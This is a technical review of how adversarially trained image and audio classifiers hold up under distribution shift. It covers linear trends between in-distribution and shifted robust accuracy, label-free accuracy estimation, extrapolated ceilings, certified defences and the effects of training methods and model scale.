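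The last term fits the suspicion about noise, because a network that reacts more strongly to small changes in the OOD images has a larger L there, even if its clean accuracy is unchanged. But L is the worst value over all OOD images, so one unusual image can determine it. With ε = 8/255 and ρ = 1, the last term alone exceeds 1 once L is above 16, and the bound then allows any error. Such a bound can guide the design of a training method, as it did for Yang and colleagues, but many patterns of results across models would satisfy it, most of them far from linear.

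*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) treats attacks and other shifts as one problem. Its guarantee extends to corruptions as long as the test distribution stays within a distance set by the adversarial limit. Most of the shifts in OODRobustBench probably exceed that distance. Raising brightness by a tenth of the full range alone changes colour values by about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual adversarial limit of 8.

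## What can the trend predict, and does it set a ceiling?

Li and colleagues use the fitted lines to predict a model's robust accuracy on shifted images from its ID robust accuracy. They also extend each line to 100% ID robust accuracy to estimate how robust future models could become. The evidence for the first use is good, but the second depends on whether the trend continues in a range where the benchmark has no models.

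### Choosing between models

A developer who can't attack every candidate on shifted images can pick the one with the highest ID robust accuracy. Li and colleagues list both ID robust accuracy and robust accuracy under dataset shift for 20 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks. In 178 of the 190 pairs these networks form, the network with the higher ID robust accuracy also has the higher robust accuracy under shift. The ID order is wrong for 11 of the 37 pairs whose networks are no more than two points apart. It is wrong for only one of the other 153 pairs, which includes HAT, the network that collapses under noise.

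On ImageNet the rule is less reliable. Among the top 20 models, ID robust accuracy predicts the wrong order under shift for 22 of 190 pairs, and some of these pairs are further apart in ID robust accuracy. A vision transformer (ViT-B) with 48.3% ID robust accuracy reaches 20.4% on shifted images, while a ConvNeXt with 52.7% reaches 19.4%. So even a model that leads by four points in ID robust accuracy may be less robust under shift than a model with a different architecture.

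### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating how robust a model will be under a particular shift, rather than just ranking it against other models, requires the line for that shift. Fitting the line normally takes labelled images from the new source, which are expensive, while unlabelled images are often easy to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate the line for clean accuracy from unlabelled images.

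Their method uses agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. They compared the ID and OOD agreement of many pairs of networks on the probit scale. When ID and OOD accuracy lay close to a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the original images and on the unlabelled shifted images.
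2. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line to them.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on the original images, which have labels.
4. Convert that accuracy to the probit scale, apply the agreement line to it, and convert the result back to a percentage.

A network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at 1.28 on the probit scale. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line gives 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, or 81.4% accuracy. The line fitted with labels gives 80.6%, which is 0.8 percentage points lower.

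A refined version also takes into account how often the network in question agrees with the others on the shifted images. For two networks A and B, with every quantity on the probit scale and a as the slope of the agreement line,

½ (OOD accuracy of A + OOD accuracy of B) = OOD agreement + a × [½ (ID accuracy of A + ID accuracy of B) − ID agreement].

In each pair's equation, only the two networks' OOD accuracies are unknown. Three networks form three pairs, which give enough equations to solve for the three accuracies. With more networks, a least-squares fit estimates them. These estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points for CIFAR-10.1, 1.5 for foggy CIFAR-10 images and 2.1 for ImageNet-V2. The average error was 5.5 points for the Camelyon17 tissue slides, where accuracy doesn't follow a line. Agreement doesn't follow a line there either, so a user can see without labels that the estimate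 is doubtful.

Baek and colleagues do not establish why the two lines match. The match seems to be specific to neural networks, since other classifiers, such as random forests, had agreement lines with a different slope and intercept.

### Agreement on attacked images

Li and colleagues measured agreement between CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models on attacked images and again found a linear relation, with an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise. They conclude that the method can predict robust accuracy too. This is promising, but accurate estimates also require the agreement line to have the same slope and intercept as the line for robust accuracy. Impulse noise is a reason for caution, because the R² for robust accuracy itself is only 0.81 there, so agreement can apparently follow a line more closely than robust accuracy does.

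Robust accuracy is harder to estimate without labels than clean accuracy, because an attacker normally needs the label to raise the loss for the correct class. A tester without labels could instead push the network away from its own answer. This is the same attack when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, the push may produce the correct answer.

If these problems can be solved, the refined version could be especially useful for finding sudden collapses. A network like HAT should agree less often with the others on attacked noisy images, which would lower its estimate.

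### How reliable are label-free predictors?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free predictors of clean accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They called a predictor effective if the rank correlation between predicted and true performance exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only four were on CIFAR-10.1 or CINIC-10. Earlier studies had mostly used corruptions, which made the predictors look more dependable than they are.

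Agreement-on-the-line did better than this overall picture suggests. It was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other predictor, although its results varied widely:

| Shifted test set | Rank correlation for agreement-on-the-line |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.85 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.79 |
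| ImageNet-A | 0.20 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 |

A negative correlation is worse than no prediction, because a user who trusts the prediction will tend to choose the weaker models. All ten predictors also performed poorly on datasets in which a misleading cue correlates strongly with the class, such as Waterbirds. For attacked images, checking the estimates on at least a small labelled sample from the new source would be sensible.

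### The ceiling argument

To estimate the best OOD robust accuracy that existing methods can reach, Li and colleagues calculate

slope × 100 + intercept,

which is the height of the line at 100% ID robust accuracy. They call the result an upper limit:

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shift | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Threat shift | 52% | 35% | 52% |

The 66% is the mean of the limits from the two CIFAR-10 lines, rounded from 66.3%. The limit is 0.64 × 100 − 6.30 = 57.7% for natural shifts and 0.79 × 100 − 4.16 = 74.8% for corruptions. The limits for single shifts differ much more, with 73% for CIFAR-10.1 and 20% for the artistic renditions in CIFAR10-R. Li and colleagues cap these limits at 100% because the linear formula can give higher values.

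The argument depends on three assumptions: the relation stays linear up to 100% ID robust accuracy, future models stay on the line, and 100% is achievable. Li and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly. They apply the limits only to existing techniques and their variants, and use these limits to argue that the field needs new methods.

One network in the benchmark already exceeds one of the six limits. The strongest CIFAR-10 ℓ2 network has an average robust accuracy of 36.7% under the new attacks, above the limit of 35%, although its ID robust accuracy is only 85.0%. This is probably because the trend line combines two sets of networks with different trends, which makes it too low for the best public ones.

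The fitted line gives the typical OOD robust accuracy of models with a certain ID robust accuracy. Even when it fits well, it isn't an upper limit, because some models lie above it and models from outside the fitted group can lie further above. For example, the clean accuracy line for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models reaches 0.94 × 100 − 12.25 = 81.8% at perfect ID accuracy, but a network trained to withstand corruptions has 83.5% clean accuracy on the same shifted images with only 96.5% ID accuracy. That network has almost no robust accuracy, so it doesn't break the robust trend, but it shows that such a limit applies only to the kind of model used to calculate it. It doesn't show whether some form of adversarial training could exceed the corresponding limit for robust accuracy.

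### Current records and the distance to 100%

The strongest CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model in the benchmark has 70.7% ID robust accuracy, so the forecast for 100% extrapolates 29 points beyond the data. On ImageNet, the gap is 40 points.

Newer models have closed only a little of this gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The highest robust accuracies on RobustBench were 75.28% for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 87.28% for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and 62.12% for ImageNet ℓ∞, and its newest model dated from 2024. The leaderboard leaves out some strong results, including at least one ImageNet model trained on web-scale data whose robust accuracy is well above 62%.

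All three leaderboard records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The method adds operations to an adversarially trained network that suppress small variations in its internal features around their mean. This raised the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%.

For a CIFAR-10 model with 75.28% robust accuracy, the overall line predicts 0.71 × 75.28 − 5.23 = 48.2% on shifted images. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* uses only the original test sets, so it can't test this prediction. Attacking the new record holders on the shifted sets would test it on models that weren't used to fit the line. It would also show whether changing a network after training moves it along the line or away from it.

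### Does the ceiling depend on the scale?

Whether the linear trend implies a ceiling on OOD accuracy depends on the scale. On the probit scale, which Miller and colleagues used, 100% corresponds to infinity, so any rising line implies that OOD accuracy approaches 100% as ID accuracy does. In raw percentages, a line with a slope below 1 and a negative intercept always implies a ceiling below 100%.

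To see how much this matters, we can draw a probit line through the weakest and strongest of the 20 listed CIFAR-10 networks, FBF (43.3% ID, 25.3% OOD) and BDM (70.7% and 44.4%). On the probit scale these points are (−0.169, −0.665) and (0.545, −0.141), which gives a slope of 0.735 and an intercept of −0.541. Converted back to percentages, it compares with the straight line of Li and colleagues as follows:

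| ID robust accuracy | OOD, straight line | OOD, probit line |
|---|---|---|
| 43.3% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| 60% | 37.4% | 36.1% |
| 70.7% | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| 75.28% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| 80% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| 90% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| 99% | 65.1% | 87.9% |
| 100% | 65.8% | 100% |

Between 43.3% and 70.7% ID robust accuracy, the two predictions never differ by more than about 1.3 points, and individual networks often lie that far from either. Fitting both kinds of line to all 20 networks doesn't settle which is better, since the typical error is 0.9 points for the straight line and 1.0 for the probit line. At 99% ID robust accuracy, however, the fitted straight line predicts 65% and the fitted probit line predicts 89%.

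The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this problem. For the straight line fitted to the 20 networks, the 95% interval at 100% ID robust accuracy is roughly 64% to 69%. That interval is narrow, but its calculation assumes that the relation is linear, which is the assumption in doubt.

Even the current record of 75.28% is too low to tell the two lines apart. They don't differ by five points until ID robust accuracy reaches about 88%.

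The limited evidence about which line is more realistic is mixed. For clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, the probit line of Baek and colleagues has an R² of 0.999. It predicts shifted accuracies of 59%, 74% and 96% for ID accuracies of 70%, 85% and 99%. A straight line through the first two points would predict only 89% for the third, so a ceiling calculated from less accurate networks would have been too low. The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models also suggest an upward bend. All 14 listed models with more than 73% ID robust accuracy lie 0.5 to 1.7 points above the group's straight line, although this could mean that their developers trained them better. Among the ℓ∞ models, however, the very best gain slightly less on shifted images than the straight line predicts.

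Attacking the same ℓ∞ networks with a smaller limit, such as 2/255, would take little compute and could provide better evidence. It would raise the ID robust accuracy of the strongest networks well above 71%. The lines would change with the limit, but the results would show whether the relation between ID and OOD robust accuracy bends as accuracy approaches 100%.

### Is perfect ID robust accuracy possible?

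Both lines also assume that a model can get close to 100% on the original images, which is probably impossible on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that held the record of 73.71% and examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled it. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

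By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels, so a classifier can't be expected to give the labelled answer for them. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different class. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the plateau that the scaling laws in the same paper predict for networks. The 90% is only a rough figure, because the study was small and the images were made to fool one particular network.

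The same problem probably affects the shifted images, perhaps more severely in fog or at low contrast, where a change of 8/255 can hide more of an object. Part of the very low robust accuracy under these corruptions may therefore be unavoidable at that perturbation limit. Showing people the attacked foggy images could test this.

Wrong labels limit accuracy on both axes, even without an attack. If 1% of the labels in a test set were wrong, a classifier that always recognised the true class would score 99%, and a classifier could reach 100% only by reproducing the errors. Shifted test sets also have labelling errors, so the probit line's prediction of 100% is no more realistic than perfect ID robust accuracy.

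An ID robust accuracy of 90% is therefore a more sensible end point for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models than 100%. At 90%, the straight line predicts 59% robust accuracy on shifted images and the probit line predicts 66%, which happens to equal the published limit. These figures are forecasts for models built with existing methods, not bounds on what is possible. By either forecast, such a model would still lose 24 to 31 points under dataset shift, so Li and colleagues have good reason to expect that better ID robust accuracy alone won't close the gap.

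## Can a training method raise a model above the trend?

A training method can improve robust accuracy on shifted images by raising ID robust accuracy, which moves a model up along the line, or by reducing the accuracy lost under shift, which lifts the model above the line and gives it a positive AER. Li and colleagues measured both effects for many training techniques, mostly on published CIFAR-10 networks. Under dataset shift, the largest gains came from moving along the line. The clearest exception is variation regularisation, which put networks about 1.5 points above the line.

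### Training for corruptions alone

CARD-Deck and PLAT are two of the leading methods on RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted images. CARD-Deck, which ranks first, combines several compressed networks. PLAT comes from research on adversarial training as a protection against corruptions. On images that are shifted but not attacked, both score above the line for clean accuracy. CARD-Deck has 96.5% clean accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% on the shifted ones, 5.4 points above the line. PLAT has 94.7% and 80.3%, 4.0 points above the line.

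Neither CARD-Deck nor PLAT withstands attacks at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. CARD-Deck has 1.0% robust accuracy on the original images and 0.5% on the shifted ones, while PLAT has 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. Out of 1,000 shifted images, CARD-Deck classifies 835 correctly without an attack and 5 under attack.

The linear classifier from the Gaussian model shows why resistance to random damage helps so little against worst-case attacks. Randomly moving each input coordinate up or down by ε typically changes the classifier's score by ε‖w‖₂, while the worst-case attack changes it by ε‖w‖₁, which is up to 55 times as much.

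AER is misleading for networks such as CARD-Deck and PLAT, because the line predicts a negative robust accuracy for them. CARD-Deck's AER is 0.5 − (0.71 × 1.0 − 5.23) = +5.0 points, higher than that of any adversarially trained network in the comparison under dataset shift. Li and colleagues therefore treat the AER of both networks as invalid.

They do report an AER for a network trained against ReColor, the attack that changes a picture's colours, although the same problem affects it:

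| Training method | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColor attacks, ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 3.4% | +2.6 |
| Attacks limited by LPIPS, ResNet-50 | 28.6% | 16.8% | +1.6 |
| PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 30.2% | +0.2 |

The ReColor network has the highest valid AER of the defences compared, but the PGD network classifies about nine times as many shifted images correctly under attack. ReColor's ID robust accuracy is 8.5%, far below the range of the fit. At that level the line predicts 0.8% robust accuracy under shift, so even a very weak network can exceed the prediction.

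### Extra images and augmentation

Extra training images have a large effect, almost all of it along the line. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a WideResNet-70-16 from the same developers:

| Extra training images | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 35.9% | +0.3 |
| Synthetic | 66.2% | 42.8% | +0.7 |
| Real | 66.0% | 42.6% | +0.7 |

The synthetic images raised robust accuracy by 9.0 points on the original test set and 6.9 points on the shifted sets. The line predicts 6.4 of those 6.9 points from the gain on the original test set alone. The remaining 0.4 points are less than the typical distance between a published network and the line, so they may not reflect any real change in the network's robustness to shift. The real images had no visible advantage over the synthetic ones, even though they came from Tiny Images, which is also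 the source of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2.

Data augmentation has mixed effects. The baseline in the next table uses only random cropping, which shifts each picture slightly. Cutout also blanks out a square, CutMix pastes in a piece of another training image, and TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength. AutoAugment and IDBH are the two schemes that lead to collapses under noise.

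| Augmentation | ViT-B, OOD robust accuracy | ViT-B, AER | WideResNet-34-10, OOD robust accuracy | WideResNet-34-10, AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 28.9% | +0.5 | 31.6% | −0.6 |
| Cutout | 30.7% | +0.6 | 31.0% | −1.8 |
| CutMix | 29.9% | +1.3 | 31.7% | −1.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 29.6% | +1.5 | 32.9% | −0.5 |
| AutoAugment | 29.8% | +0.7 | 32.2% | −1.9 |
| IDBH | 32.1% | +0.5 | 33.0% | −1.4 |

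Li and colleagues average the results for the two networks and conclude that every advanced scheme except TrivialAugment lowers AER under dataset shift. Those four schemes lower AER by 0.8 to 1.3 points on the WideResNet, but none of them lowers it on the vision transformer. With only one network of each kind, it's impossible to tell whether this difference comes from the network's design or some other detail of training.

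A scheme that lowers AER can still be worth using. IDBH gives both networks their highest robust accuracy on shifted images, because it raises ID robust accuracy by 4.5 points on the transformer and 3.1 on the WideResNet. The one clear failure is Cutout on the WideResNet, which raises ID robust accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers robust accuracy on shifted images by 0.5.

### Four changes to adversarial training

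Li and colleagues single out four methods that might exceed the predictions of the linear trend:

- Variation regularisation looks for the two permitted perturbations of an image that make the network's internal features differ most, and penalises that difference.
- Hypersphere embedding rescales the features and the weights for each class to a fixed length, so that only the angle between them affects the answer.
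- MMA (max-margin adversarial training) estimates how far each image is from the decision boundary and tries to increase that distance, instead of using one perturbation limit for all images.
- Adaptive smoothing mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, and adjusts the mix for each image.

Li and colleagues summarize their findings without separating dataset shift from threat shift, but the results for the two are very different. Each cell below gives the value for a PGD-trained comparison network, then the value for the method.

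| Method | Robust accuracy, dataset shift | AER, dataset shift | AER, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation regularisation | 31.6% → 31.8% | −0.6 → +1.5 | −2.8 → +6.6 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 32.1% → 32.4% | −0.9 → −0.7 | −1.9 → +16.2 |
| MMA | 22.2% → 24.7% | −0.4 → 0.0 | −1.3 → +10.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 42.6% → 43.3% | +0.7 → −1.0 | −1.7 → +9.4 |

Hypersphere embedding, MMA and adaptive smoothing make large gains only under threat shift, when the attacks are unfamiliar. Hypersphere embedding, for example, raises average robust accuracy under the six new attacks from 27.9% to 46.2%, but improves robust accuracy on shifted images by only 0.4 points.

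Even the threat-shift gains need a further check, because methods that rescale or mix a network's outputs can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Li and colleagues compared MM5 with stronger attacks, but they didn't do the same for ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA, which they ran with settings from earlier work. Attacks designed for these networks would show how much of the gain is real.

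MMA adds 2.5 points of robust accuracy on shifted images, the most of the four methods. About 2 of these points come from its higher in-distribution (ID) robust accuracy, so MMA mainly moves the network along the trend line. The network it is compared with is also weak, and the MMA network, at 24.7%, is still far behind the best ones.

The comparison for adaptive smoothing depends on the baseline. The PGD network in the table has 66.0% ID robust accuracy, against 69.5% for adaptive smoothing. The BDM network at the top of the leaderboard is closer, at 70.7%, and is a WideResNet-70-16, like the robust component of adaptive smoothing. Under dataset shift, BDM has 44.4% robust accuracy and adaptive smoothing has 43.3%, both about a point below the trend line. Adaptive smoothing has higher clean accuracy on shifted images, 79.1% against 76.0% for BDM.

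### What variation regularisation costs

Variation regularisation is the only one of the four with a clearly positive AER under dataset shift. The fairest test compares two ResNet-18 networks, because the design is then the same:

| ResNet-18 | Clean, ID | Robust, ID | Clean, OOD | Robust, OOD | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% | 30.2% | +0.2 |
| Variation regularisation | 72.9% | 48.9% | 56.4% | 31.4% | +1.7 |

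The regularised network correctly classifies fewer shifted images than the PGD network, but 56% of those images are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 47% for the PGD network. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern, because the regularised network's lower clean accuracy gives it a smaller attack term. MMA doesn't fit the prediction, because its AER is slightly higher than its comparison network's even though its attack term is larger.

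The 1.2-point gain in robust accuracy is small compared with the 8.2 points of clean accuracy that the regularised network loses on the same shifted images. If attackers alter only some of the images, the network is more accurate overall than it would be without regularisation only when they alter more than about 87% of them. A developer could get the same 1.2 points without rising above the trend line by increasing ID robust accuracy by about 1.7 points. Extra training images increased ID robust accuracy by several times that amount and raised clean accuracy too.

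### Training on several attacks

Combining adversarial training with methods for distribution shift seems a natural next step, and MSD+REx is one attempt to do so. MSD trains a network against several kinds of attack, while REx, a distribution-shift method, penalises differences in loss between groups of training data. MSD+REx treats each attack as a group, aiming to make the network learn features that work under all of them.

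The resulting ResNet-18 has 43.3% ID robust accuracy and 26.2% on shifted images, against 49.4% and 30.2% for the ordinary PGD network. Its AER is slightly higher, at +0.5 compared with +0.2, but this doesn't help anyone who needs robust accuracy, because the method moved the network down the trend line. The network also did slightly worse under threat shift, with 26.1% against 27.9%.

Training against a mixture of attacks without REx did no better under dataset shift. A ResNet-50 trained on the average loss over ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor attacks has 22.4% robust accuracy on shifted images and an AER of −0.8. Varying the attacks evidently doesn't replace varying the images, and Li and colleagues suggest using groups of data instead of attacks in future combinations.

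### Training on several sources of images

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on images from several sources and attacked them on images from a source they had never seen. In PACS, for example, the sources are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on both unaltered and attacked images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. These are the results with PGD training, measured with AutoAttack:

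| Dataset | Clean, training sources | Clean, unseen source | Robust, training sources | Robust, unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 79.7% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| CAMELYON17 (medical) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

Much of the robustness carried over in four of the five cases. The exception is TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. Under attack, the network still recognised only one in seven of the images it had classified correctly at the new location.

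Clean accuracy follows no linear trend on the tissue slides in CAMELYON17. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on slides from four hospitals and tested on a fifth. At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by 4 points and robust accuracy by 22. Among slides classified correctly before an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack dropped from 87% to 67%. A hospital that tested such a classifier only on its own unaltered slides would see just the 4-point drop.

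Alhamoud and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES. In all five cases, TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than PGD training on both the training sources and the unseen source, which agrees with the positive trend in OODRobustBench. But two methods are too few to fit a line, and the gains differ widely. On PACS, TRADES raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points on the training sources and 1.3 on the unseen source. On CAMELYON17, the gains were 2.5 and 6.5 points, although results there varied by about 4 points between runs.

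These experiments compare training methods, not numbers of sources, so they don't show whether training on several sources raises a network above the trend line. One could test this by training one copy of a network on one source and another copy on three, with the same total number of images, and attacking both on the fourth. The main comparison would be between the three-source network's robust accuracy on the fourth source and the value predicted from its robust accuracy on familiar images.

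### Certified defences

Unlike an attack, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a certified defence proves that no perturbation within some distance can change the answer. The most common kind, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise of size σ to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the network picks the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

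r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius r is 0.32. If fog lowers p_A to 0.7 and raises p_B to 0.3, the answer stays the same but the radius shrinks to 0.13. Corruption can therefore remove most of a guarantee without causing a single error.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measured this loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They tested three ways of training smoothed networks and averaged the certified radius over all images, counting it as zero for wrong answers. The networks were fairly robust to noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mainly affect fine detail. Under fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast changes, which mainly affect coarse structure, the average radius fell by up to 54%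 at the highest severity. The two more advanced training methods raised the radius on the original images but didn't prevent the drop.

Sun and colleagues added single-frequency wave patterns to the images to check that this wasn't peculiar to one set of corruptions. All three networks had small average radii, below 0.3, when the pattern had a low or medium frequency. Training with noise seems to prepare a network for noise-like changes but not for others. Fog and contrast are also among the worst corruptions for ordinary adversarial training, so the two kinds of defence share this weakness.

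Their remedy, FourierMix, randomly changes the strength and position of the frequencies in the training images and encourages consistent predictions across the altered versions. It improved certified robustness on shifted CIFAR-10 images by an average of 18.3% over other augmentation schemes. Because this average covers only shifted images, it doesn't show whether FourierMix reduces the loss under shift or improves robustness overall. Telling the two apart would require plotting each network's certified radius on the original images against its radius on the shifted ones.

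The loss can also be much smaller. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the average certified radius of a smoothed ResNet-50 fell by only about 6% on an unseen PACS source, and by about four times as much on images from an unseen hospital. A standard measure of visual similarity didn't predict the size of the loss. Photographs were the least similar to the other three PACS sources, yet robustness carried over to them best.

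### Removing misleading cues

In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to keep certified networks from relying on misleading cues. Their method, GLEAN, trains on two sources in which a cue matches the class to different degrees. It penalises the network unless the same final classifier works well for both, which discourages use of the cue. GLEAN also limits the change in the network's features to at most L times the change in the image, so a certified radius R in feature space guarantees a radius of at least R/L in the image.

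They tested GLEAN on three two-class tasks. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in 80% or 90% of the training images, and in the test images the relation was reversed. The table gives the average certified radius with σ = 0.12:

| Task (misleading cue) | Best of four earlier methods | GLEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Small or large digit (colour) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Smiling or not (hair colour) | 0.12 | 0.23 |
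| Animal or vehicle (drawing style) | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The earlier methods are a weak baseline because they had learned the cue and so did worse than guessing, with at most 33% accuracy even at a radius of zero. The test sets contain equal numbers of both classes, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right half the time, and no perturbation could change its answer. With the number of noisy samples that Qiao and colleagues used, this classifier's average certified radius would be about 0.23, roughly the same as GLEAN's. GLEAN does recognise the images better, with 62% to 64% accuracy at a radius of zero, so it clearly reduces reliance on the cue. But the results are not evidence of a large gain in certified robustness under shift.

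The theoretical guarantee also has a gap, because it carries over from one source to another only for images that the network maps to the same features, and nothing ensures that the network will do this for a new source. Qiao and colleagues report results only for the shifted test images, so we can't tell whether GLEAN is above or below a trend.

### Bird recordings

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, studied a natural distribution shift in audio. They trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird and tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, which include background noise and overlapping calls. The networks classify spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time, so an attacker can perturb the inputs much like images.

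Adversarial training improved clean performance on the field recordings of bird sounds. Averaged over seven test sets, class mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, a network that compares sounds with learned examples. The gains tended to be larger where the field recordings differed more from the training recordings, though seven test sets are few for such a comparison. In the image experiments of Alhamoud and colleagues, however, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen source in every dataset.

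Robustness under attack improved much less. Heinrich and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attack does no harm. Under a PGD attack that maximises the classification loss with perturbations of up to 0.01, adversarial training raised the score from 0.02 to 0.10 for the ConvNeXt and from 0.03 to 0.15 for AudioProtoPNet. With perturbations of up to 0.05, all networks scored almost zero, even though the training had used perturbations of up to 0.1. This may be because the training used one-step attacks, which a network can learn to resist while remaining vulnerable to attacks with many steps.

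AudioProtoPNet appeared far more robust when the attack tried to change the network's internal features instead of its answers, scoring 0.56 at a limit of 0.05. But an attacker who wants wrong answers would use the stronger attack, which targets the answers directly. Heinrich and colleagues don't compare these scores with scores on attacked recordings like those used in training, so the improvement could lie along a trend or above it.

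### Recent image classifiers

Newer work on adversarial training still often tests attacks and shifts separately. *Generalist++* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. That must be accuracy without an attack, because such a network has only about 50% robust accuracy even on the original images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) plots accuracy against attack strength, then tests unattacked images with altered contrast. Its method, RTDA, does fairly well on both.

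*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tests SAFT, which adapts a pretrained vision transformer by changing only some of its weights, under attack on shifted images. The test sets are 1,000 images per corruption type at the highest severity, CIFAR-10.1, and 10,000 images from CINIC-10. SAFT ranks first under attack on every shift, but a network that was simply more robust on the original images would probably do the same. The ranking is therefore consistent with movement along the trend line as well as a rise above it. Fitting a line to PGD results for many networks on the same test sets would distinguish the two.

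## Do larger models and more training data reduce the loss?

Larger adversarially trained networks classify more shifted images correctly under attack than smaller ones. They also usually lose more percentage points to the shift, as more robust networks generally do. Most of the gain from scale comes from moving along the trend line. Some families of networks rise above the line as they grow, but others fall below it.

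### Three size series

Li and colleagues compared three families of networks, each a single design that one team trained in three sizes. The CIFAR-10 family consists of WideResNets. The two ImageNet families are ResNets from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and ConvNeXts from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). The first layers of these ConvNeXts, called a convolutional stem, scan the image in overlapping steps instead of cutting it into separate patches.

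| Network | Parameters, millions | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | AER, dataset shift | AER, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 60.9% | 38.5% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.3% | 41.0% | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 | 64.8% | 41.4% | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 32.0% | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 39.8% | 12.4% | −1.1 | −1.7 |
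| ResNet-152 | 60 | 43.6% | 14.1% | −1.3 | −3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 52.7% | 19.4% | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 56.2% | 21.8% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 57.8% | 23.1% | +0.8 | −0.6 |

As WideResNets get larger, their robust accuracy follows the linear trend almost exactly. The largest has 11 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its robust accuracy is 3.9 points higher on the original images and 2.9 points higher on the shifted ones. The trend predicts a gain of 2.8 points on the shifted images. The loss under shift grows slightly, from 22.3 to 23.4 points, while retention stays at about 64%.

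For each additional point of ID robust accuracy, the linear trend predicts a gain of 0.49 points on shifted images. Of the two ImageNet families, the ResNets gain less (0.42 points) and the ConvNeXts gain more (0.72 points).

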